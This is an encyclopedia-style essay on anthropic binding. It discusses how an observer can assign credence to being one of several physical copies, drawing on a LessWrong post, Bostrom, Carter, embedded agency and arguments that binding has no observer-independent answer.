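# Anthropic binding and embedded agents: can "which observer am I?" have a correct answer without a privileged viewpoint?

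## The question, its origin and its terms

Anthropic binding is the link between a point of view and the physical system that has it. The term comes from anthropic reasoning, the part of philosophy and probability theory concerned with what people may infer from their own existence and position in the world. People usually don't need a theory of this link, because each person has one body and never has to work out which body it is. They need one when several systems are equally good candidates for the system that has a given point of view.

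Suppose the same mind runs on two machines, one heavier than the other. Both have the same memories and thoughts, and each asks which machine it is. Introspection can't help, because both find the same things. Complete engineering drawings don't obviously help either, since they show that one machine is heavier, which both already knew. What probability should each give to being the heavier one, and does any fact make one probability right and another wrong?

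### A post about two brains

mako yass (2021), in *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding*, gave the puzzle this shape. The post appeared on 30 December on LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss rationality, decision theory and AI. Readers are to imagine that they are one of a pair of brains and cannot tell which. Different fates await the two, so each has to prepare differently, and both are selfish, so neither can simply plan for the good of the pair. One brain is an older model with twice the mass of the other. The lighter one consists of three redundant instances that run in step and drive a single body.

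The triple brain resembles an existing engineering technique. In the comments, mako yass pointed to triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a component do the same work and the majority output is used. Another commenter described how flight computers do this. In each cycle, all the computers receive the same sensor readings and the same previous output, each calculates a result, and the majority result is used, so a computer with a temporary fault can rejoin on the next cycle.

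Then comes the question: "What is your probability that you're the heavier brain?" One half is the reflex answer, and mako yass thinks it indefensible if it rests on ignoring how the brains are built, since a rule that counts physical copies gives 1/4 and a rule that goes by mass gives 2/3. What such a rule assigns to a system is the system's anthropic weight, meaning how much it counts when you ask how likely you are to be it. (mako yass writes "anthropic measure" or "binding weighting".)

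One commenter, ike, called the question meaningless. mako yass offered a more concrete version: if you used a pair of mirrors to read the model number on the back of your head, how likely is it that you'd see the heavier brain's number? This makes the question look like an ordinary prediction, but most of the difficulty remains. Everyone knows beforehand that if both brains use mirrors, one will read the heavier model's number and the other will read the lighter one's, so the only uncertainty is which reading will be yours.

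For mako yass, the stakes are moral as well as selfish. In the post, they treat anthropic weight as basically the same thing as how much another being's joy or suffering should concern us, so building a heaven for artificial brains of negligible weight would be a catastrophic waste. That the two are the same is a further claim, which mako yass supports mainly by reporting that their own values work this way.

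Philosophers had already written about duplicate brains. Zuboff (1990) imagined a mad scientist who removes your brain, lays it on an operating table with an exact duplicate, and feeds both the same stimulation through electrodes. In a separate paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether two brains in identical states have one experience between them or two. He argued for two, and also that unreliable or partly parallel hardware could in some cases produce a fractional number of experiences. The triple brain in the LessWrong post raises the same questions.

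The post drew about forty comments, and in one of them a user called jollybard denies that the question has any correct answer. The user argues that anthropic binding cannot be a metaphysical primitive, because recognising an algorithm in a physical system takes counterfactuals, which only a reasoner inside the world can use. A metaphysical primitive is a fact that holds without being grounded in anything else, including anybody's purposes or ignorance. An electron's charge is primitive if nothing deeper explains it, but a national border is not, since it depends on treaties and the people who keep them. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as "had you pressed 7 instead of 8, the calculator would have shown a 7". A physical system that runs an algorithm is said to implement it; for example, a phone and a laptop can both implement the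 same chess program.

mako yass gave some ground in reply, allowing that on some accounts the link could be just a construct of agents. To a different commenter, who had concluded that no rational theory of the link exists, mako yass answered that there does indeed seem to be no theory yet, but that this is no principled reason to stop looking for one.

"Binding" also has an established meaning in neuroscience. The neuroscientist's binding problem is to explain how a single brain, which processes colour, shape and movement in different places, combines the results into one experience of, say, a red ball rolling past. *The Reality of Wholes*, an essay on the views of the consciousness research group QRI, is about binding in this sense. It discusses what structure reality must have for unified experiences to exist. Anthropic binding is the question of which lump of matter a point of view goes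 with, assuming that the point of view is already unified. A solution to the neuroscientist's problem might well help to settle whether the triple brain has one point of view or three, but an observer who had that solution would still not know whether they were the heavy brain or the light one.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

Much of the disagreement under the post comes from people answering different questions. There are at least four:

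1. Which physical systems have a point of view?
2. Which of them am I?
3. What credence (degree of belief) should I give to being each one?
4. What should I do?

A simpler puzzle separates the question of who has a point of view from the question "which one am I?" Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, describes a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know all this, and each has to guess the colour of his own cell. Nobody disputes that the hundred prisoners are the ones with a point of view. "Which one am I?" has a plain answer, which each prisoner learns by stepping outside. Most of the people Bostrom asked thought that, before stepping outside, a prisoner should have 90% credence that his cell is blue.

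He backs that number with an argument about bets. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90% of them win, while if they all flip coins only half do. Bostrom admits that this isn't enough, because a rule that happened to give each prisoner the right colour by name would do better, and no prisoner could know which such rule to pick. So he adds that if the prisoners share one credence, 90% is the only value at which an outsider could not arrange bets on which they would collectively be certain to lose money. The example doesn't need a lottery that assigned people to cells. The prisoners may have been there since the beginning of the universe, as long as they don't know which colour is theirs.

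The two brains are harder because even the first item on the list is disputed. Nobody has settled whether the triple brain has one point of view or three, so any credence that depends on how many points of view there are is uncertain too. It's also unclear what stepping outside the cell would mean if the link between a brain and a point of view were only a way of talking.

Some people think the list of questions is too long. A commenter called Signer held that anthropic weight is just a measure of how much one cares, since probabilities are only numbers to multiply by utilities. On this view, the question of what to believe is part of the question of what to do. The essay *Anthropics without Reference Classes* ends by recommending that you think of yourself as the collection of all your copies, so that you no longer need to answer "which of them am I?" Either view may be right, but each needs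 an argument, and listing the questions separately shows where that argument is needed.

### Being somewhere in the world

A subsystem is any part of the physical world that someone picks out by drawing a boundary, such as the left half of a brain or a teacup together with the air inside it. An observer is anything that could sensibly ask "which one am I?", so a prisoner in the dungeon is an observer and the wall of his cell is not. What qualifies is part of the dispute. Bostrom easily rules out rocks, armchairs, plants and bacteria, but finds it harder to classify a gifted chimpanzee, a person with severe brain damage, somebody who has never heard about the experimental set-up, and a superintelligent computer.

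An outside description is a complete account of the world given from no one's position in it. It lists every subsystem and everything that each one does. The standard examples, collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), suggest that an observer couldn't learn from it which subsystem he is. In one, by the philosopher John Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five on the sixth floor.

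David Lewis answered the objection that Lingens just hasn't read enough books by imagining two gods who know every truth about their world as seen from outside. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis argued that they have nothing more to learn about the world, so the knowledge they lack must be of another kind. He suggested that they may lack it because they see every part of their world equally well, and so can't pick out the perspective from which they are looking.

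Philosophers represent the missing information with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked position in it, such as a person at a time. The actual world with the mark on Lingens at noon and the same world with the mark on the librarian at noon are two different centred worlds. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about where the mark goes. The prisoner's 90% credence that his cell is blue is self-locating, whereas his certainty that ninety cells are blue is an ordinary belief about the world.

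"Location" here need not mean a place. In Perry's best-known case, a shopper (Perry himself) follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, until he finds that the sack is in his own cart. He knew which aisle he was in, but not that he was the shopper he was looking for. Likewise, the heavy brain and the light brain may each have a full floor plan of the laboratory and still not know which set of hardware is theirs.

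### Sampling from a reference class

A reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself when you reason about your position. In the dungeon example, it is the hundred prisoners. Two principles use reference classes, and both formulations below are Bostrom's.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. In the dungeon, this gives the 90%.

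Under the self-indication assumption, your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Other things being equal, a hypothesis with twice as many observers as another is twice as probable.

The two come apart when the number of observers is in doubt. In another of Bostrom's cases a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, in separate rooms. The rooms are dark. With self-sampling alone, each man should give heads a credence of 1/2. When the lights come on and you find that your beard is black, heads drops to 1/3, because a black beard was certain on tails and only an even chance on heads:

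$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{black}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If you add self-indication, heads starts at 2/3 in the dark, since it brings two men into being instead of one, and the sight of the black beard takes it back to 1/2. (Usage has shifted since. As the reference entry *Self-Indication Assumption* points out, people now tend to use that name for what Bostrom treated as the two assumptions combined.)

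The same case shows why it matters who belongs to the reference class. If the second room held a rock instead of the white-bearded man, the black-bearded man should keep his credence in heads at 1/2 even under self-sampling alone, because he could never have found himself being the rock. If it held a chimpanzee, it would be unclear what his credence should be.

Neither assumption settles the case of the two brains. Both brains certainly exist, so self-indication is of little help. Self-sampling gives a probability of 1/2 of being the other brain if the triple brain is one observer, and 1/4 if it is three. Both figures assume that each observer is equally likely to be drawn. Bostrom says explicitly that the self-sampling assumption as stated specifies neither the reference class nor the "sampling density" over it. That density is the anthropic weight mako yass was asking for, so self-sampling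 needs it as an input.

### Agents inside the world

Many formal models of rational agents leave no room for this predicament. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He can be unsure which game he is playing. He might even be unsure which figure on the screen his controller moves, but that is a question about the game, and pressing a button would normally settle it. Because he is not part of the game, he never has to ask which thing in it is *him*.

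Emmy is a robot and an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and acts on, made of the same stuff and smaller than it. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent can reason about itself and improve itself, and that it has no well-defined channels for input and output. The missing channels matter here because a world bigger than Emmy has room for copies of her. If a second robot runs her source code and has had the same experiences, an outside description of the world contains two parts that match her, and neither has a channel to anything outside the world that would single it out. Emmy may take herself to control both robots or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around what Demski and Garrabrant call "yourself". They list anthropic reasoning among the open problems for embedded agents and describe it as reasoning about how many copies of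 yourself exist.

Their formal counterpart to Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and weighs every computable environment that could be producing them. In Demski and Garrabrant's image, it conceives of its environment as having a slot that the agent fits into, so the answer to "which one am I?" is fixed in advance. Emmy has no slot, so any answer for her must come either from facts about the world or from something she supplies herself.

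Not everybody thinks the slot is a mistake. *Anthropics and Embedded Agency*, an essay that connects the two literatures, defends something close to Alexei's standpoint. It holds that a first-person perspective is primitive, like an axiom, so reasoning starts from it and cannot analyse it further. It also holds that a probability of being this person rather than that one is meaningless. A person could accept the first-person perspective as an axiom for reasoning without believing that the world contains a metaphysically primitive first-person fact.

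## Rules for weighing which physical copy you are

Most rules for anthropic weight have the same form. You list the physical systems that could be you, given everything you know, and assign each one a weight that can't be negative. Your credence that you are system $i$ is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

$$P(\text{I am } i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Only the ratios between weights matter, so it makes no difference whether you weigh brains in grams or tonnes. The formula doesn't specify which systems to include or which of their properties to use as the weight. It also fails if the weights add up to infinity, which can happen in an infinite universe.

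Suppose the same mind runs in two robot bodies. Body A has one 6 kg processor that draws 60 W. Body B has three redundant 1 kg processors that each draw 30 W and vote on every output. You have one of these bodies and can't tell which.

| What you weigh | Body A | Body B | Probability of being in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Processors | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Mass | 6 kg | 3 kg | 2/3 |
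| Power | 60 W | 90 W | 2/5 |
| Distinct patterns | one pattern, common to both | one pattern, common to both | no split |

Weighing by mass and weighing by power favor different copies, because B's hardware is lighter in total but uses more electricity. In the pattern row, if identical patterns count only once, the list has a single item, and the formula gives it a probability of 1 without dividing that probability between the bodies. mako yass puts the pattern theory's answer at 1/2, which requires the additional assumption that a pattern belongs equally to every body that runs it.

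### Counting, and the trouble with slicing

People answer the question about the hundred prisoners by counting, but with brains it isn't obvious what to count. One argument for counting bodies is that each body commands the same amount of force, labour or votes. mako yass calls this the force theory and rejects it because equal power doesn't imply an equal chance of being the observer. Counting processors follows the hardware more closely, but it needs a sharp line between one mind and the next. Nora Belrose objected in the comments that in many cases no such line exists, and that for some systems it won't even be clear whether there is a mind to count.

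A thought experiment about slicing makes the problem worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, invented aliens called Ebborians, whose brains are like flat sheets of paper with electric charges running along them. An Ebborian reproduces by splitting its brain through the thickness into two thinner sheets, each of which carries on the same computation. A processor with thick wires could be split in a similar way, by cutting every component lengthwise to make two thin processors. Both would compute exactly what the thick one did, but there would be two processors to count instead of one.

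If you think that such a cut shouldn't change the total weight, then the thick processor must have had the weight of two thin ones all along. Suppose that weight depends only on thickness, and write $w(t)$ for the weight of a processor of thickness $t$. The requirement is then

$$w(t_1 + t_2) = w(t_1) + w(t_2)$$

for every way of cutting, and if weights are never negative, the only solutions are $w(t) = ct$ for some constant $c$. So a rule that began by counting has turned into a rule that weighs. This is the route that mako yass took from number to mass in *The Mirror Chamber*, a science-fiction story that makes the same points as the 2021 post.

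Counting also gives inconsistent answers when copies can merge again. In Yudkowsky's story, an Ebborian considers being split so that 500,000 thin copies wake in green rooms and three much thicker ones wake in red rooms. If he counts copies, he should be over 99.999% confident of seeing green. But if the green copies then fuse into one Ebborian and the red copies into another, there is one of each, and counting gives 1/2. His credence of ending up as the green one therefore depends on whether he counts before or after the fusion, and a person who could arrange such splits and fusions could make almost any outcome look likely to himself. Weighing copies by thickness avoids this problem as long as nobody adds or removes material.

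Counting copies doesn't commit us to weighing them, though. Weighing assumes that the left half of an uncut processor is a thinker in its own right, which there is reason to doubt. If "you" were only the left halves of all your neurons, the right halves would be part of your environment, and you would receive an enormous amount of input from them in addition to what comes through your eyes and ears. Nobody notices such input. What you know about your inputs and outputs fits the whole brain, however thick, much better than it fits a slice.

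### Mass and energy

The reason to weigh copies by mass is that a heavier brain contains more of what mako yass calls the apparent basic stuff of existence. mako yass mostly favours a rule of this kind, with doubts. Belrose also saw an advantage in it, because mass varies continuously, so you never need to decide exactly where one mind stops.

The biggest problem with weighting by mass is that nearly all matter is lifeless. In an April Fools' Day essay, *I found a wild explanation for two big anomalies in metaphysics*, mako yass assumes that every bit of matter carries some anthropic weight, then notes that most of what exists is clouds of hydrogen. If hydrogen counts and weight depends on mass, you should be astonished to find yourself alive. The essay considers a possible solution, in which civilisations eventually turn most of the universe into hardware for simulated living beings. mako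 yass gave up on this idea partway through writing the essay, because once the usable energy runs out, the matter will stay lifeless for far longer than it was ever alive. You could stipulate that matter in that state has no weight, but that seems almost as arbitrary as stipulating that lifeless matter in general has none.

Restricting the list to brains removes the hydrogen but leaves a smaller version of the same problem. The commenter avturchin pointed out that much of a brain's or computer's mass may do no computing. You could remove most of it, such as the casing or the auxiliary circuits, without affecting the current computation. If mass counted, bolting a lead plate to your robot body would make you more likely to be in it, which would be strange.

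avturchin therefore proposed weighing by the energy that goes into computing, an idea that came from thinking about the Ebborians. Assume that there is a smallest possible amount of energy that any computation can use. Then you can regard a brain as a stack of minimal computations, like an Ebborian sliced as thinly as physics allows, and its weight is the number of slices. avturchin thought that this also deals with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance out of randomly moving particles and last for a moment. A human mind uses perhaps 1 W for its computations, on avturchin's estimate, and a Boltzmann brain 10 to 30 orders of magnitude less. mako yass wasn't sure that this is enough, because disordered universes might be so much more common than orderly ones that the total energy of the Boltzmann brains is still larger.

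Belrose's objection applies to both mass and energy, because both rules give less weight to more efficient hardware, even if the experiences are exactly the same. Suppose someone replaces each of B's 30 W processors with a 10 W model that runs the same program. The weight of B drops from 90 to 30, and the probability of being in A rises from 2/5 to 2/3, although whoever is in B notices no change. Anyone who accepts that result must also accept that improving a computer's power supply can reduce how much the person running on it counts.

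It's also unclear which energy to include. Particles in a processor are always moving and pushing on one another, and mako yass asked why this doesn't count as a flow of energy with the shape of the computation. The motion produces no waste heat, but it's unclear whether that matters metaphysically. avturchin replied that the chaotic motion can be seen as a sum of very many different computations, each with a tiny energy and hence a tiny weight. This assumes we can say which computations a jumble of particles performs, and people disagree about whether any fact settles that.

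### Information, and Carter's perceptor

Belrose suggested that weight might instead follow how much information a system processes per second, reasoning that a system with more computing power can have more experiences. Efficient hardware would then not reduce a system's weight. Identical computations on parallel hardware would still add up, so if all four processors in the illustration handle the same number of bits, the probability of being in A is 1/4, the same as by counting processors. Any such rule has to specify which bits count. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather processes a great deal of information, but few people would conclude from this that they are probably its forecasting program. Belrose had in mind a kind of information processing that amounts to consciousness, so the rule depends largely on a theory of consciousness. Belrose later abandoned the proposal after hearing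 an argument that the number of copies of an agent is undefined in the general case.

Brandon Carter, the physicist who introduced the term "anthropic principle", had already worked out an information rule in much more detail. In *Micro-Anthropic Principle for Quantum theory*, Carter (2005) tried to make sense of quantum probabilities when there are several observers. Suppose Erwin Schrödinger opens the box and sees whether his cat is awake. His colleague Eugene Wigner, who hasn't phoned him yet, still assigns probabilities to both outcomes. The problem is how one theory can treat both men on the same footing when each uses probabilities suited to his own information.

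Carter distinguishes the observer, a physical system such as Wigner, from the perceptor, an abstract subject who learns which observer he is only when a perception happens. For each perception, Carter multiplies the ordinary quantum probability that a given observer has it by the anthropic weight of being that observer at that moment.

For the weight, Carter considers several candidates. His own earlier work gave every sufficiently human-like observer the same weight. That is too crude if you want to compare a child who dies in infancy with an adult, so a refinement makes the weight proportional to lifespan, and someone who lives for 80 years gets 80 times the weight of someone who lives for one. But a year of a cat's life may not be worth a year of a person's. Carter picks up a suggestion by Freeman Dyson that the amount of information processed matters more than the passage of time. If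 an observer could be having any one of $N_e$ distinguishable perceptions at a given moment, the weight is

$$w_e \propto S_e = \log_2 N_e.$$

In quantum theory you get $N_e$ by taking the number of dimensions of the space that represents all the observer's states and dividing by the number that a single perception takes up. (This assumes that each perception takes up equally many.)

His example is a cat with two relevant states of mind, awake or dreaming, and a master with four. The master may be awake and see the cat awake, awake and see it asleep, or asleep and dreaming either of those things. The cat has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit and the master has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so a perceptor has a probability of 1/3 of being the cat and 2/3 of being the master. Each of the six states of mind then has a probability of 1/6. Counting states instead of taking logarithms would give the same probabilities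 here, because 2 and 4 are in the same ratio as 1 and 2. If the master had eight states, the logarithm would give him a probability of 3/4, whereas counting states would give 4/5.

Carter's rule doesn't directly help with the two robot bodies. The same mind has the same number of possible perceptions on either set of hardware, so every observer gets the same weight, and the answer is 1/2 if the three voting processors are one observer and 1/4 if they are three. The rule is also hard to apply to real brains. Dyson had used the heat a human body gives off, about 200 W, to calculate that it produces around $10^{23}$ bits of entropy in a single moment of consciousness. Carter points out that the mind itself must process vastly less information than that, but he has no way to measure how much.

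The perceptor is useful because it could have been any of the observers, so "Which observer am I?" has several possible answers, each with a weight. But Carter says very little about what perceptors are. There may be one that is all of us in turn, or a huge number, and he treats the choice as a question for theology because it makes no difference to the predictions.

### Whether an exact copy adds anything

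The pattern rule holds that running the same computation again adds no weight, which seems natural if only the information matters. Its appeal comes partly from a principle about comparing brains. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* argues that the important question about two brains is whether you could tell them apart from the inside, without mirrors or outside examiners. You couldn't detect a difference in mass or wattage that way. But ignoring what a brain is made of doesn't require ignoring how many such brains exist.

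mako yass objected to the pattern rule by way of computer simulations. A simulation that was short of computing power might notice that two brains are doing the same thing and run the shared part only once, with small labels attached for "heavy" and "triple". Basic physical reality doesn't compress itself like that, mako yass argued, so it has no reason to treat two brains as one. A commenter called Owlteeth, who finds the pattern rule natural, asked how anybody could know this: if a simulation can merge identical computations, why can't base-level reality? mako yass conceded that the argument wasn't a conclusive refutation. It was meant to expose the reasoning by which people tend to arrive at the rule.

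Bostrom (2006) gives better arguments in *Quantity of experience*. He calls the view that two identical brains have two experiences Duplication, and the view that they have only one Unification. Suppose you could make an exact copy of a brain in severe pain. Under Unification the copy would add no pain, so pain would give you no moral reason not to make it. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought likely from the cosmological data. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, so under Unification nothing anyone did could cause any pain or pleasure that wouldn't exist anyway.

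Bostrom's other main argument is that the pattern rule would undermine evidence from measurements. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 K. Even if that is the true temperature, some observers in an infinite universe get a reading of 3.1 K through faulty instruments or hallucination. Normally you could assume that you probably aren't one of them, because they are rare. Under the pattern rule, each distinct experience counts only once, however many people have it, so these observers are no longer rare and your reading is no evidence of the temperature. Similarly, mako yass argues that under this rule you should expect a bizarre life, because there are more distinct ways for a life to be bizarre than to be normal.

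Bruno, a contributor to an online mailing list, called the moral argument "wishful thinking". He held that ethics survives even if all experiences occur, because some histories are still rare relative to others. He is right that an unwelcome consequence doesn't make a claim false. But Bostrom had suggested that the implications for ethics and evidence are part of what it *means* to say that there are two experiences. Bruno's reply also relies on relative frequencies, which a strict pattern rule discards.

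The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom could find was by Arnold Zuboff. In Zuboff's case, a surgeon swaps the two brains on the operating table piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, you never jump across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides from the start. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that at every moment each lump of matter has its own experience, whichever lump you call the original.

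To work out when a second experience begins, Bostrom imagines dividing a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. He first draws an imaginary plane along the length of each wire, placed so that no current crosses it. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, and finally pulls the halves far apart. Drawing the plane can't create a second experience, and moving two insulated computers apart shouldn't either, so adding the insulation must. No current was crossing the plane, but if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation removes that possibility. Bostrom concludes that such counterfactual links seem crucial to how many minds there are.

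This gives a defender of counting a reply to the slicing argument. The cut lets the halves respond independently to different inputs, so the thick processor can have a weight of one and the two thin ones a combined weight of two. But this reply implies that a sheet of insulation that never stops a single electron brings a new mind into existence. It also makes the count depend on what would have happened, and jollybard thinks this dependence disqualifies anthropic binding from being primitive.

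Bostrom argues for fractional experiences by imagining a computer with unreliable components that all happen to behave perfectly during one run. If the components are only slightly random, the computer has surely run the program, but if they ignore their inputs altogether, it has only produced a sequence of accidents that looks like the program. Bostrom finds a sharp cut-off between these cases implausible, so he suggests that the quantity of experience falls gradually, and that a system might have, say, 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel no fainter to its subject, but there would be less of it, in the sense that one person in pain is less pain than two. With that number in the weighing formula, the probability that you are the copy on a reliable computer rather than on this one is 1/1.85, or about 54%. Fractions also weaken Belrose's objection to counting, since a count that can take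 any value doesn't need a sharp line between minds.

### What could count as evidence

The obvious experiment is to test the rules with the mirrors, but an onlooker who collects the reports learns nothing from it, because both model numbers are read whichever rule is correct. Suppose you read body A's number. This had a probability of 2/3 under the mass rule and 1/4 under the rule that counts processors, so your reading favours the mass rule by a factor of 8/3. But whoever is in body B reads B's number, which had a probability of 1/3 under the mass rule and 3/4 under the processor rule, so that reading favours the processor rule by a factor of 9/4.

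Repeating the copying doesn't test the rules either. If every night for ten nights someone copies each existing mind into one body of each kind, there will be 1,024 minds at the end, with every possible record of As and Bs among them. Some records will fit the mass rule and others the processor rule. To say which records are typical, you have to weigh the minds that hold them, which requires the rule you were trying to test.

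mako yass saw part of this problem. Each of us has a single data point, the association between one human brain and one moment of experience, and nobody can witness another without leaving their own behind. mako yass even doubted whether the data point is a real observation, since no information passes from basic reality into the brain to report where the experience landed.

People do sometimes argue from the single data point. The philosopher John Leslie considered a rule on which a person's weight is proportional to their number of quantum branches. If the branches keep multiplying throughout life, almost all of your weight lies in your last moments, and Carter remarks that Leslie's own survival refuted this prediction. The mass rule seems to fail in the same way, because we aren't hydrogen clouds. But a commenter on *I found a wild explanation for two big anomalies in metaphysics* replied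 that you should count only observers who can think about anthropics, which makes it unsurprising that you aren't hydrogen. The data point can also be used as evidence against a theory of the world instead of a rule. Dyson had conjectured that life could adapt to a cold, distant future and process information without end. Carter holds his own rule fixed and takes our being warm, carbon-based creatures as strong evidence against this conjecture, but he admits that the argument depends entirely on accepting that kind of weighting.

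Another response is that without evidence you should say 1/2. A commenter called Ape in the coat compared the two brains to a child whose father will drive him in one of two cars, a blue one with three passenger seats or a red one with one. On this view, if the child knows nothing about how his father chooses, he should give each car 1/2, and it would be silly to think that the universe prefers cars with more seats. But the child could also spread his ignorance evenly over the four seats and get 3/4 for the blue car. Knowing how the father chooses would settle the matter, but we know of no comparable process that puts people into brains. In a related complaint, *Antropocentric Bias* argues that anthropic reasoning fails to connect with ordinary selection effects in statistics.

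Arguments like Bostrom's about the background radiation are better, because they depend on whether we could still learn anything under a given rule. They give us a strong reason to reject the strict pattern rule in a very large universe. They don't help us choose between counting, mass and energy, because people with correct readings get far more total weight than people with incorrect ones under all three, unless brains that are heavy or use a lot of energy are unusually prone to error.

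The rule that Carter calls autocentric gives all the weight to whoever you already find yourself to be. It predicts your position with certainty, so it would be the best rule if only fit with the data point mattered, and no observation you make could count against it. Carter grants that the rule is logically admissible but rejects it because it fails to treat comparable observers alike. This objection appeals to fairness between observers rather than to anything they could have observed.

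## The argument that no outside fact ties an observer to a system

If no observation could ever favour one way of weighing copies over another, there may be nothing for a weighting to get right. jollybard reached a similar conclusion in the comments under mako yass's post, by a route that starts from algorithms. The source is a forum comment of three short paragraphs, and a reader has to supply some of its premises. In steps, the argument is:

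1. To be an observer is to run a certain algorithm.
2. Whether a system runs an algorithm depends partly on what it would do with other inputs.
3. Claims about what would have happened otherwise hold only for a reasoner with incomplete knowledge.
4. The universe is not such a reasoner, and neither is an all-knowing being.
5. So anthropic binding is not a metaphysical primitive.
6. So the question of which system you are has no correct answer.

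jollybard states steps 4 and 5 outright, and step 6 a little more cautiously, as not seeing how there could be a correct answer. Step 2 is nearly explicit, since jollybard describes an algorithm as "a box that you can feed any input into". A calculator that shows 12 when you type 5 + 7 is adding only if it would have shown 13 for 6 + 7. Step 1 is implicit. jollybard begins by saying that we can't solve the problem of the two brains until we know what it means for a physical system to implement an algorithm, which makes sense only if being an observer has something to do with running one.

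The comment states only part of step 3. According to jollybard, you seem to have had a choice of keys only because your brain is uncertain about the world and can therefore consider alternatives. A being that knew everything would have none to consider. (jollybard doubts that such a being is possible, but asks us to imagine the universe as one.) jollybard's claim is about who can *use* counterfactuals, but the argument needs the stronger claim that they aren't true or false for anyone else. jollybard also moves from what it takes to *recognise* an algorithm to what it takes for one to exist. You need eyes or sonar to recognise a whale, but whales would still exist if nobody had either. jollybard has to hold that running the algorithm, and not just recognising it, depends on a reasoner.

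mako yass offered a restatement. A class of experiences is an algorithm, algorithms exist only as abstractions, and the multiverse can't consider abstractions, so binding must be a construct of agents. jollybard agreed with this summary, but it leaves out the counterfactuals, and the argument is weaker without them. The number three is an abstraction too, yet a lithium atom has three protons whether or not anything considers the number. Counterfactuals are supposed to explain why algorithms are different.

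Whether steps 2 to 4 are true depends on what implementation is and on whether counterfactuals still apply given complete knowledge. Step 1 and the final inference raise separate problems.

### Does an observer have to be an algorithm?

mako yass had no need to accept step 1. If a brain's anthropic weight depends on its mass, the weight doesn't depend on which algorithm the brain runs, and nobody has to ask what the brain would have done with other inputs to find out that it is heavier.

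The philosopher John Searle rejected step 1 but accepted much of the rest. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argued that computation isn't intrinsic to any physical system, because a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to someone who gives it that role. He compared computers with chairs. A natural object might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as one only relative to someone who uses or regards it as a chair. He held that minds, however, have their content intrinsically, so running a program can't be what makes something a mind. He had already argued for that conclusion with his Chinese Room, in which a person follows every step of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word.

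jollybard and Searle therefore share a premise and reason from it in opposite directions. Both hold that whether a system runs an algorithm depends on somebody's point of view. jollybard takes observers to be algorithms and infers that binding depends on a point of view too, while Searle takes it as certain that minds don't depend on anyone's interpretation and infers that they aren't programs. I am surer that a toothache exists whether or not anyone interprets it than I am of any theory on which minds are programs, and most people probably are too, which favours Searle's direction.

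The shared premise is disputed. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer agrees with Searle that whether a system implements a computation depends only on what an observer ascribes to it. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) critically examines Searle's arguments for this premise. If the premise is false, both jollybard's argument and this argument of Searle's fail, but Searle's Chinese Room argument doesn't depend on it.

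Searle's examples of intrinsic facts come from biology: hearts pump blood and green leaves photosynthesise, whatever anyone thinks about it. If having a point of view is like that, a machine could run the same program as your brain and have no point of view. Other opponents of step 1 tie experience to physical causal structure. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so an ordinary computer could simulate a brain exactly and still have the wrong structure for experience.

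Rejecting step 1 in this second way doesn't avoid the rest of the argument. Integrated information theory derives a system's causal structure from how the system would behave if its parts were in other states. If counterfactuals hold only for reasoners with incomplete knowledge, the argument applies to causal structure as much as to algorithms. It may apply even to the biological view, if calling the heart a pump implies that the blood would stop without it.

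Some people accept a version of step 1 so strong that they don't need the other premises. A contributor to *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, another LessWrong discussion, holds that "which version am I?" is meaningless because you *are* the algorithm, and that it makes no difference how many redundant machines run you. On this view, asking which machine you are is like asking which of its performances a song is. jollybard's conclusion then follows directly, but only if you are the algorithm itself and not a particular run of it. This view is a form of functionalism, which another participant warns is a controversial assumption.

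### From "not primitive" to "no correct answer"

Many facts aren't primitive. The temperature of a gas, for example, depends on the motion of its molecules, but a thermometer can still give the wrong reading. So step 6 can't follow merely from binding being grounded in something else. The argument has to rely on binding being grounded in a reasoner's ignorance.

Even when an answer depends on a point of view, it can generally still be right or wrong. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither figure is the passenger's one true velocity, but "95 km/h relative to the track" is wrong. "It is raining here" can be true in Bergen and false in Cairo at the same moment. A loaf of bread has a price only because people buy and sell, but a customer who thinks a €3 loaf costs €2 is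 wrong.

It helps to separate three senses of "correct":

- An answer is *independently* correct if it is true whatever any reasoner knows, believes or wants. That one brain has twice the mass of the other is correct in this sense.
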